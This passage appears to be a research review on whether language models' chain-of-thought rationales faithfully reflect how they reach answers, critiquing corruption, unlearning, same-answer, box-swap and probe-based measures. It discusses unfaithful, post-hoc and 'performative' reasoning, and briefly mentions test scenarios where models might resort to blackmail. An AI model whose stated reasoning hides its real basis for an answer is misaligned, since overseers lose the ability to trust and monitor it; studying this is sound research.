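Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at single steps and measured changes in confidence, which can show an effect even when the answer stays the same. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the result with the full, correct rationale. Let $d$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. Their measure is the percentage by which this lead shrinks:

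$$100 \times \frac{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupt}}}{|d_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If the lead falls from 2 to 0.5, the result is 75. It exceeds 100 if a wrong answer overtakes the right one, and is negative if the lead grows. (Ye and colleagues also divide each lead by the typical spread of the model's scores, to make models comparable. But they use one constant per model, which cancels out of the fraction.)

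The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On the GSM8K word problems, the average was about 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek and 61 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles about invented creatures, the averages were 21, 84 and −52. The models generated at most 30 tokens per problem, too few for most rationales, so the researchers seem to have supplied the rationales themselves. If so, the results show how the models react to supplied text, not whether they rely on their own reasoning.

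Ye and colleagues call Gemma's negative result "anti-faithful" because Gemma was right 99% of the time but became more confident when they damaged the reasoning. They conclude that its rationale is a post-hoc justification. But a model that ignored the text would score about 0, so a score of −52 means the text had a considerable effect. Gemma may have become more confident because the text was shorter. When the right answer is "false", changing "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus" could also make that answer seem more likely.

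Ye and colleagues' main finding is a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the rationale, where corruption does the most damage and after which further steps supposedly add little. But the most damaging point varied across models and tasks, from 63% of the way through (step 5 of 8) to the last step, for both Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting the later text mixes two effects. A small drop at step 12 could mean that the model doesn't use step 12, or that the first 11 steps were already enough.

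On the word problems, the deletion also means that the last number in the model's input is often the false result of the corrupted step. If the model tends to repeat the last number it is given, a late mistake will greatly reduce its accuracy whether or not it follows the argument.

### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found exactly this tendency in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The main experiments use GSM8K, where the answer is a number the model must write, so they aren't multiple-choice tests. Liu took problems that each model had solved, changed the numbers in its rationale, and had it state the answer immediately. The table shows how often the answer was still right. (The sets of problems differ slightly between rows, and the forced format disrupted Gemma even with the original text.)

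| Rationale the model read | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| All numbers wrong except the answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Steps right, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Steps right, text cut before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No rationale | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

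Corrupting every intermediate number made almost no difference as long as the right answer was still there, while correct steps were nearly useless when a wrong answer followed them. When Liu removed the wrong answer, Qwen's accuracy rose from about 8% to 40%, so the wrong answer had kept the model from finishing a calculation that it could sometimes do. In about three quarters of the recovered cases, only one operation was missing.

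Qwen and Llama copied a wrong number more often when it was presented as the answer. When Liu added "the answer is" and a wrong number, they repeated it 89% and 88% of the time, compared with 45% and 26% for the number alone. Gemma copied only 12% to 19% of wrong numbers on the subset of problems where the test worked properly. The larger models also copied less, with Qwen2.5-7B at about 10% and Llama-3.1-8B between 5% and 32%.

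Liu also reports that when the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in the rationale about 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence for a shortcut than the edits are, because a model that works through a problem, makes a mistake and reports the result will also give the last number it wrote as its answer.

Copying the result is a sensible way to finish a rationale. The experiments cover only the final stage, in which the model reads a finished text and states an answer. Liu makes no claim about how the model produced the result, and it may have needed every step to do so. A test that corrupts the steps but leaves the stated result in place will show no dependence on the steps, even if the model could not have reached the result without them.

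The same problem can arise with lettered options whenever a rationale ends "so the answer is C". Anyone testing a small model should therefore delete that sentence before editing the steps, or have the model regenerate the rest of the rationale after the edit. But copying can't explain all the results. Shuffling the steps preserved 68% to 87% of the rationale's benefit on GSM8K, but on logic puzzles with three lettered options, Qwen kept only 44% of its accuracy above chance and Llama only 21%. The order of the steps seems to matter more on the puzzles, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

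### Erasing a step from the model

Deleting a sentence from the prompt doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. If the sentence "salt lowers the freezing point of water" disappears, a model that knows this fact can still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove a step's content from the model's parameters. Their test has five stages:

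1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly and again after writing a rationale. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. They split the rationale into sentences.
3. For one sentence, they train a copy of the model to make its content words less likely. Other sentences serve as a check that keeps the copy's general behaviour close to the original's.
4. The altered copy answers the question directly, with no rationale in the prompt.
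5. They repeat this with a fresh copy for every sentence.

If $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ is the answer after erasing sentence $i$, the rationale counts as faithful when $y^{(i)} \neq y$ for at least one $i$. The researchers rank the sentences by how much erasing each one lowers the probability of the original answer. If erasing the sentence about the freezing point lowers the probability of the original answer, "salt", from 67% to 20%, that sentence scores 0.47.

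Tutek and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, using about 230 questions from each of four datasets. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini insert a mistake into the text. The first number in each cell is the percentage of rationales for which erasing a step changed the answer, and the second is the percentage for which inserting a mistake did.

| Model | ARC, harder questions | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
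|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Erasing changed more answers than the mistake test did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The researchers infer that edits to the text may underestimate faithfulness. But part of the gap could come from their version of the mistake test, which changed one sentence and kept the later ones, so the model could still read the correct steps and often the original conclusion. In the 2023 version, the model continued its reasoning from the mistake.

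The main worry about erasing a step is that the training can change answers for reasons unrelated to the erased fact. When Tutek and colleagues checked for this, scores on MMLU barely moved, and roughly 95% to 99% of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same. But a rationale counts as faithful if erasing any one of its steps changes the answer, so small side effects add up. For Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA, 1.8% of the other answers changed per erased step, and the rationales average 8.5 steps. If these side effects were independent, they would change about 14% of answers (1 − 0.982⁸·⁵), which is most of the 22% in the table. For Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, the same calculation gives about 23%, far below the measured 71%.

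Tutek and colleagues call their percentages a lower bound, because an answer can also stay the same when the erasure fails or the model has another route to that answer. But accidental changes raise the percentages, so they aren't a strict lower bound. The more thoroughly the steps were erased, the more often the answers changed (a correlation of about 0.93). Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the rationales are generally faithful, but stronger erasure could also do more accidental damage.

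When a post-hoc rationale gives the model's real reason, such as that salt melts ice, deleting that sentence from the rationale won't change the answer. Erasing the fact from the model might, which would be evidence that the model had used it. However, erasing can't test rationales that changed the model's answer, because the method requires the answers with and without a rationale to match. Zaman and Srivastava face the same restriction when they apply the method to hinted questions.

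How convincing people found a sentence was only weakly related to how much it affected the models' answers. In a study of 100 cases, participants rated how well a sentence supported the model's answer, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing it.

### Ways an edit can mislead

An edited sentence is usually one the model would not have written. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared such edits with resampling, in which the model generates the replacement sentence itself. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had almost no effect on the outcome, while resampled ones had much larger effects. The outside edits often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the models ignored or soon overwrote them. A step may therefore be important even if editing it barely changes the outcome.

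*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing shortened the reasoning by about 60% in most of the models tested and made their answers less robust, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt that would have kept them checking. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore poor evidence that the original wording contained a hidden code. In the same experiments, random insertions often made the reasoning more than 50% longer, and longer still in smaller models, so a model may do a lot of extra reasoning to recover from an intervention even when its answer doesn't change.

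A capable model may also rightly correct an inserted mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a correct GSM8K solution, either intact or with a false calculation inserted, and let them finish it. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems for some of these models.

| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
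| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The models' continuations suggest that a model can use its rationale whether or not an inserted mistake changes its answer. In one problem, the false step was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the error, replaced 89 with 33 and solved the problem, which it could only do by reading the step closely. GPT-4o-mini accepted a false sum of 54 buttons instead of 56, halved it and answered 27 instead of 28. The mistake test usually treats a changed answer as evidence that the model relies on its rationale. That interpretation may mislead when it implies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignores its rationale and Ministral 3B relies on it heavily.

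Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then gave the right figure without identifying the wrong one. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found evidence that different mechanisms produce faithful and unfaithful recoveries from errors, so open corrections are worth counting separately from silent ones, which requires reading the continuations. This matters even for small models, since Ministral 8B still got 69% of the problems right after a false step.

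An edit can also change the answer without the model using the edited step. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal took a solution to a problem about someone who does five more squats each day and inserted a remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45. The answer changed because the remark led the model to misread the problem, not because the model adopted the false sum as a step in its argument.

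Even when a model follows the edited text, it may have first reached its answer another way. Suppose a model picks salt for the icy sidewalk because it has often seen the question in training, and writes a sound rationale about freezing points. A researcher changes the rationale to say that salt helps ice form, and the model switches to sand. A written argument can evidently change the model's answer, but the freezing point may have played no part in its original choice. Cox and colleagues' misleading rationales may have overturned early answers in the same way.

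## Whether smaller models depend less on their rationales

Researchers can compare a model's direct answer with its answer after a rationale, which is simpler than editing the rationale. This test takes only two answers per question, so they can run it on many models, and most of the early evidence about model size comes from it.

### The same-answer rate

The same-answer rate is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. If $a(q)$ is the letter a model picks directly and $a(q, r)$ is the letter it picks after its rationale, the rate over $N$ questions is

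$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a(q_i) = a(q_i, r_i)\right].$$

If the answers agree on 80 of 100 questions, $S$ is 0.8. A lower $S$ suggests the answers depend more on the rationales. The test is equivalent to cutting off the whole rationale. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used it as a shortcut because it predicted the results of the full cutting and mistake tests well.

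Lanham and colleagues applied it to a series of Anthropic's models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on six of the eight tasks, all except AQuA and LogiQA. A plot of the same-answer rate against model size looks like a V with its lowest point at 13 billion.

Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models couldn't yet use a rationale, since writing one barely improved their accuracy. The larger models could often answer without one. Results on addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers supported this explanation for the larger models. The same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and models of the same size had a higher rate on easier versions. They concluded that only models within a certain range of ability on a task seem to produce faithful rationales.

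On this account, models under 10 billion parameters would depend little on what they write. But the explanation for the small models is incomplete, because if a model can't do a task and guesses at random among four options, its two answers will agree only 25% of the time. A high same-answer rate in a weak model must come from something other than random guessing.

### Correcting for letter bias

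Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, traced it to letter bias. They repeated the experiment on the same eight tasks with three families of open models: Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion), and FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion).

In the Pythia models, the rate followed a V shape like the one in the 2023 study, but with its lowest point at about 1 billion parameters. In Llama 2, the rate tended to rise with model size. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend, but some of its results look like errors. On both sets of ARC science questions, the published figures for the 11.3-billion-parameter model are identical to those for the 77-million-parameter model and close to chance, although the 2.85-billion-parameter model answered 65% of the harder questions correctly.

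The smallest Pythia model is an extreme case of letter bias, and picked A every time. When it answered directly, it scored 100% on TruthfulQA's original order, where the right answer is always A, but 26% after Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options. A model like this gives the same answer with and without a rationale because it always picks the same letter, not because it has settled on an answer to the question.

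To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked for the direct answer again, and measured how often the model kept the same letter. With $\tilde{q}_i$ for the shuffled question, this share and the corrected score are

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a(q_i) = a(\tilde{q}_i)\right], \qquad C = \frac{S}{B}.$$

Two imaginary models, each answering questions with four options, show how the correction works:

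- A model that always picks A has a same-answer rate of 1. Shuffling never changes its letter, so $B$ is 1 and the corrected score is still 1.
- A model that is always right also has a same-answer rate of 1. After a random shuffle, the right option keeps its letter about a quarter of the time, so $B$ is about 0.25 and the corrected score is about 4.

The correction therefore separates two models that had looked the same. When Bentham and colleagues applied it, the V in the Pythia results became much shallower because the smallest models' high scores fell. But the corrected score also followed accuracy closely. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, was 0.74 between accuracy and the corrected score, compared with 0.025 between accuracy and the same-answer rate. The researchers concluded that the corrected score may simply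 be measuring accuracy, and advised against using it to judge faithfulness.

### Why the corrected score follows accuracy

The two imaginary models suggest the reason. The formula doesn't limit the score to between 0 and 1. With four options the score can reach about 4, but only for a model that consistently recognizes the same options. Neither model's score depends on its rationales.

In a simple case, the corrected score is exactly proportional to accuracy. Suppose a model answers a share $K$ of the questions correctly with or without a rationale and picks at random on the rest. Its two answers agree on all of the first group and a quarter of the second, so $S = K + (1-K)/4$, which is also its accuracy. After a shuffle, its letter stays the same a quarter of the time in both groups, so $B$ is 0.25. The corrected score is therefore four times the accuracy. If $K$ is 0.6, the accuracy is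 0.7 and the corrected score is 2.8.

Now suppose the rationale lets this model solve half of the questions on which it would otherwise have guessed. Its accuracy with a rationale rises to 85%. But its direct guesses still match the answers it gives with a rationale only a quarter of the time, so $S$ stays at 0.7 and the corrected score at 2.8. Both measures track the accuracy of the direct answers and do not change when the rationales become useful.

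Bentham and colleagues tried a second correction that is easier to interpret. They ordered the options differently for the direct answer and the answer after a rationale, then counted how often the model chose the same option, regardless of its letter. Under this correction, a model that always picks A scores about 25%, and a model that is always right scores 100%. The table shows some of their results on the harder ARC questions.

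| Model | Accuracy of direct answers | Same-answer rate, same order | Same-answer rate, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 25.0% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia 410M | 26.0% | 84.0% | 24.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 25.2% | 38.2% | 22.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24.6% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.2% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.2% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.1% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

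All the Pythia models were guessing, but how strongly they favoured certain letters changed with size. Reordering the options removes the pattern, so the turning point at 1 billion parameters has nothing to do with reasoning. For the Llama models, the rate in the last column is within about three points of the accuracy, as the simple calculation predicts. The match was worse on LogiQA, where the Llama models' rates were 8 to 10 points above their accuracy, presumably because they often chose the same wrong option twice.

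Bentham and colleagues point out that this version changes the order and adds a rationale at the same time, so either could cause a changed answer. The version's R² with accuracy was even higher, at 0.862.

Bentham and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's smaller models, which may not have had the same bias as Pythia. Still, their results remove the main reason to think that very small models ignore useful rationales. The rise among capable models remains, since larger Llama models still reached the same answer more often on most tasks.

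That rise is harder to interpret. In slides about the paper, Bentham and colleagues ask whether larger models' rationales are less faithful or whether current tests can't find the evidence. A larger model may use the facts in its rationale even when it answers directly, a possibility that Tutek and colleagues later tested in small models by erasing steps. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which classifies individual rationales as faithful or unfaithful, found that accuracy and faithfulness don't necessarily rise together, so high accuracy isn't evidence of faithfulness either.

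### Tracking swapped boxes

The same-answer rate doesn't distinguish a model that used its rationale from one that reached the same answer twice in different ways. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task that models can rarely do without writing out their reasoning.

Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes out what every box contains after each swap, then gives the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random answer is right 4.2% of the time. The task is serial, because each step needs the result of the one before, and it isn't multiple-choice.

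Xin gave each model the beginning of a solution containing one wrong arrangement and let it continue. For example, if the boxes start as A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the correct arrangement is B, A, C, D. Xin might replace it with C, A, B, D. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written text will give C, A, D, B, while one that has kept track internally or goes back to the start will give B, A, D, C. No judge model is needed because every arrangement can be computed exactly.

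The study covers 25 models, including eight training checkpoints of OLMo 2 and a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B. Each model answered 1,800 problems in each condition. The table shows the results for the chat versions. Step accuracy is the share of a model's own, unedited solutions that were correct up to the point of the edit.

| Model | Step accuracy | Answer followed the edit | Followed the edit, own steps correct |
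|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6% | 26.7% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7% | 85.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6% | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 28.8% | 42.7% |
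| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 72.5% | 75.8% |

In the Qwen family, the answer followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time at 14 billion. Each range covers the base model and the chat version. A curve fitted to the ten Qwen models reaches its halfway point at about 1 billion parameters and then levels off. Other families needed more parameters to follow the edit as often. For example, Llama 3.1 8B followed it less often than Qwen3-1.7B.

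Step accuracy predicted these differences far better than size did. Across all 25 models, step accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with how often the answer followed the edit. Xin acknowledges that this correlation could be automatic, since a model that can't carry out a swap can't carry an error forward either. To address this, the last column of the table includes only problems on which the model's own steps had been right. Among the 12 models with a step accuracy of at least 50%, the rate in that column still rose with size, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps than a large model's does, even when the small model gets the steps right.

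This conclusion goes further than the data support. The control covers the steps before the edit, but to follow the edit a model must also get every later swap right. A model that gets each swap right 98% of the time will complete 12 more swaps without a mistake only 78% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will do so 99% of the time. The second model would follow the edit more often even if both relied completely on the text.

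The ways the models failed to follow the edit support this reading. Qwen3-0.6B gave some other wrong arrangement in 55% of cases and no valid answer in 24%. It returned to the correct arrangement in only 3%, which is no more than chance would produce, and no model did so more than 6% of the time. The small models therefore failed to follow the edit mostly because they made mistakes, and there was almost no sign that they had reached an answer independently of the text. The experiment is good evidence that larger models use written steps more reliably, but weaker evidence that small models ignore them.

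Xin also asked the models to answer directly, without written reasoning. With four or more swaps, the capable models were right 4.1% of the time on average, the same as guessing. With only two swaps, the accuracy of the Qwen chat models rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. Larger models had begun to solve the shortest problems internally, and Xin expects that they will eventually depend less on the text for such problems.

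### When the answer becomes readable

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, large models can often answer without the reasoning steps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined this by tracking a model's answer through its rationale in three ways. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far. They also interrupted the model and made it answer. Finally, they had a monitor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or report that it couldn't tell.

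If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing as if it were undecided when its activations already favour one option. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the model's final answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

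They compared this 671-billion-parameter model with four smaller models distilled from it, using a corrected version of MMLU. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole rationale, rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion, 73.4% at 32 billion and 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the rationale. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor, especially early on, so their text lagged less behind the answer they seemed to have reached internally.

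Boppana and colleagues suggest that smaller models know fewer answers in advance and therefore need to write more to find them. That fits the data, but the comparison has weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 differs from the four smaller models in training as well as size. Three of those four, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave similar results at the start of the rationale. Many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed completely, which the researchers think may reflect unstable training of the probes. A low score may therefore mean that the probe was poor, not that the model was undecided. DeepSeek-R1's text also caught up with the probe faster than the smaller models' text did, so it was less open about the model's answer at first but not throughout.

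The difficulty of the questions mattered at least as much as model size. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the course of the rationale. If the probe's accuracy rises by 10 points and the monitor's by 80, the difference is roughly 0.7. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder GPQA questions, where the probe also started close to chance. The model had often settled on its answer early on the easier questions, but it seemed to work out the harder ones as it wrote. They left the small models out of the GPQA comparison because the questions were too hard for them.

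### Whether the model needs the steps

These results are consistent if a model's dependence on its rationale depends on whether it can answer without the steps, rather than on its size alone. Large models can answer many MMLU questions directly, so their rationales often don't affect the answer. No model up to 14 billion parameters could track four swaps directly, so the answer had to come from the written steps. Xin reconciles the box experiment with the 2023 results in the same way.

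An experiment on much larger models points in the same direction. For *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote short reviews that contained either one clue to the reviewer's opinion or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. They then deleted single sentences from the models' rationales. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B, a deletion changed the answer 3% to 18% of the time with one clue, and 28% to 35% of the time with conflicting clues. The same models depended more on their rationales when they had conflicting clues to weigh.

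This leaves three possibilities for a small model on a multiple-choice test. If it is near chance both with and without a rationale, as the Pythia models were, its same-answer rate mostly measures letter bias. If it is near chance when it answers directly but does well after writing a rationale, as most of the small Qwen1.5 models did in the arithmetic experiments described earlier, it almost certainly needs the rationale. If it does equally well both ways, like Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, the rationale may be unnecessary for most questions. Which case applies to a model can vary between tests, and even between questions within a test.

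On a given test, a smaller model often gets fewer questions right without a rationale, so it has more need of one. It also has to be able to write a useful one. The 2023 study found that rationales brought little benefit below 13 billion parameters, but that limit was specific to the models of the time. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both gained a lot of accuracy from their own rationales, and Qwen3-4B gained more.

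Depending more on a rationale is not always better. ReTraceQA found that smaller models more often reach right answers with faulty reasoning, so a small model that relies heavily on its rationale may be relying on false claims. It may also be less able to recover from them. Larger models recover more often from inserted arithmetic errors. Xin attributes this to their ability to recalculate a figure from the question, whereas correcting a wrong arrangement of boxes would require redoing every swap. Dependence on a rationale also does not imply that a model will acknowledge outside influences. Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged a hint.

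### Reinforcement learning instead of size?

Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, not model size, determines whether a model uses its reasoning steps.

Their test measures necessity, the share of sentences in a rationale whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency, the share that produce the original answer on their own. The score is necessity multiplied by one minus sufficiency. If removing either of two sentences from a six-sentence rationale changes the answer, and one sentence is enough by itself to produce the original answer, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or 0.28. The table shows necessity for some of their models on movie-review sentiment (positive or negative) and on GSM8K, along with the training they ascribe to each model.

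| Model | Training, according to the study | Sentiment | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models (0.8B–8B), average | not classified | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | general-purpose | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | general-purpose | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | general-purpose | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| o4-mini | reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | reinforcement learning | 39.8% | 91.3% |
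| Grok-4, reasoning mode | long reasoning without it | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | long reasoning without it | 6.4% | 88.7% |

The first row weakens the claim that smaller models depend less on their rationales. On GSM8K, removing a sentence from the rationale changed the small models' answers 55% of the time, compared with 1% to 11% for most of the large general-purpose models. On sentiment, where a small model can answer by reading the review, the figure was 8%. This difference is consistent with models depending more on a rationale when they need it to reach the answer, although some of the 55% may come from unstable answers. The small models' figures are also averages over only 100 examples per model.

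The labels are a bigger problem. The model listed as DeepSeek-R1-32B is a Qwen model distilled from the large DeepSeek-R1, and the 70-billion-parameter version is a distilled Llama model, so their high scores are evidence about distillation. Basu and Chakraborty also acknowledge that Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how it trained the reasoning mode, and that they classified it by its behaviour. Grok-4's low scores can't support a claim about training, because they were the basis for its label. Nemotron-Ultra, which they put in the group without reinforcement learning, scored almost as high as o4-mini on GSM8K.

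That leaves o4-mini as the main support for the claim, and its sentiment results are hard to believe. When the model was shown the review and a single sentence from its rationale, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have matched the original about half the time, even without the review. The model probably often returned nothing that the scoring program could recognize as an answer. The program would then have counted most deletions as changing the answer, which would make necessity look very high. The same fault may explain why another model, Kimi-K2.5, got 0% of the two-option sentiment questions right without a rationale, since even a model that can't do the task should be right about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty ruled out a problem with the format after trying three prompts, and concluded that the model can't answer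 without writing its steps.

Low necessity is also weaker evidence of an unused rationale than Basu and Chakraborty suggest. If two sentences each say that a review is negative, removing either one leaves the other, so neither is necessary even if the model relies on them. Basu and Chakraborty reply that explaining GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% by redundancy would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. But their formula gives 1,000 as the maximum, and with only two lines, any one sentence can be removed without changing the answer.

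Other evidence doesn't favour reinforcement learning either. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with it, often settled on its answers early in *Reasoning Theater*. Boppana and colleagues' probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step in 215 of 522 MMLU rationales. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning changed their direct answers about as rarely as ordinary models, while distilled models changed them far more often. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

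Xin provides a cleaner comparison, because the base and chat versions of each Qwen3 model have the same size and the same initial training. On problems where they got the steps right, the two versions followed the edit at rates within 3 percentage points of each other at 4 billion parameters and above. The only large gap was at 1.7 billion, where the chat version followed the edit 86% of the time and the base version 58%. The chat version was also much better at the task, with a step accuracy of 93% compared with 53%. On this task, later training seems to have increased dependence mainly by making a weak model more capable.

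Xin's result is limited too, because Xin didn't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of the later training and switched off Qwen3's long reasoning mode. The base models with at least 4 billion parameters also already followed the edit at least 93% of the time, which left little room for training to raise the rate. Basu and Chakraborty tried a more direct approach, rewarding a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters when removing a step changed its answer. The model earned more reward than it did when trained for correct answers alone, but they trained it on only 200 problems and did not measure afterwards whether its answers depended more on its steps.

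## How far the measures agree and how to combine them

To find out whether training of this kind makes rationales more faithful, researchers need a measure of faithfulness they can trust. Testing such a measure directly would require rationales for which someone already knew how the model had reached its answer, and usually nobody does. A measure of soundness is easier to test, because an expert can look up whether a rationale's claims are true, such as whether salt lowers the freezing point of water.

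Researchers compare the measures with one another, or with labels from people who read the rationales. Disagreement in either comparison can reveal a bad measure, but agreement is weaker evidence that a measure is good, because two measures can share a fault.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that most faithfulness tests measure self-consistency instead. These tests change a model's input and check whether its outputs still fit together. For example, one test inserts a mistake in the rationale and checks whether the answer changes. A model could be self-consistent even if separate parameters produced its answers and its explanations, and the same parameters could produce answers that contradict one another. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness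 but not sufficient.

One comparison ran eight tests on 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The share of explanations there that counted as faithful for the base version of Llama 2 7B was 1% in a hint test, 58% in a test that inserted mistakes, and 65% in a test of explanations written after the answer.

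This spread doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because they look for different faults. The results for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, are more worrying. On the same task it scored 0% when they cut the rationale, replaced it with filler or inserted mistakes, and 100% when they paraphrased it or planted a hint. One fact explains all five scores: GPT-2 kept its answer whatever they did to the text. The first three tests expect a faithful model to change its answer, and the other two accept an unchanged one. (The version of the hint test described earlier counts only answers that switch, so it would have had nothing to count.)

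Parcalabescu and Frank also repeated the tests three times for seven models on one task. The results of the existing tests varied widely between runs, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits of this kind. It estimates how much each token of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation by hiding random sets of tokens and recording how the output probabilities change. If $\mathbf{a}$ lists the contributions to the answer and $\mathbf{e}$ lists the average contributions to the explanation, the score is

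$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the words "salt", "ice" and "professor" contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the answer "sand", but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the rationale. The score is 0.32, which suggests that the professor's remark mattered more to the answer than to the rationale. If the contributions to the answer were instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score would be 0.98.

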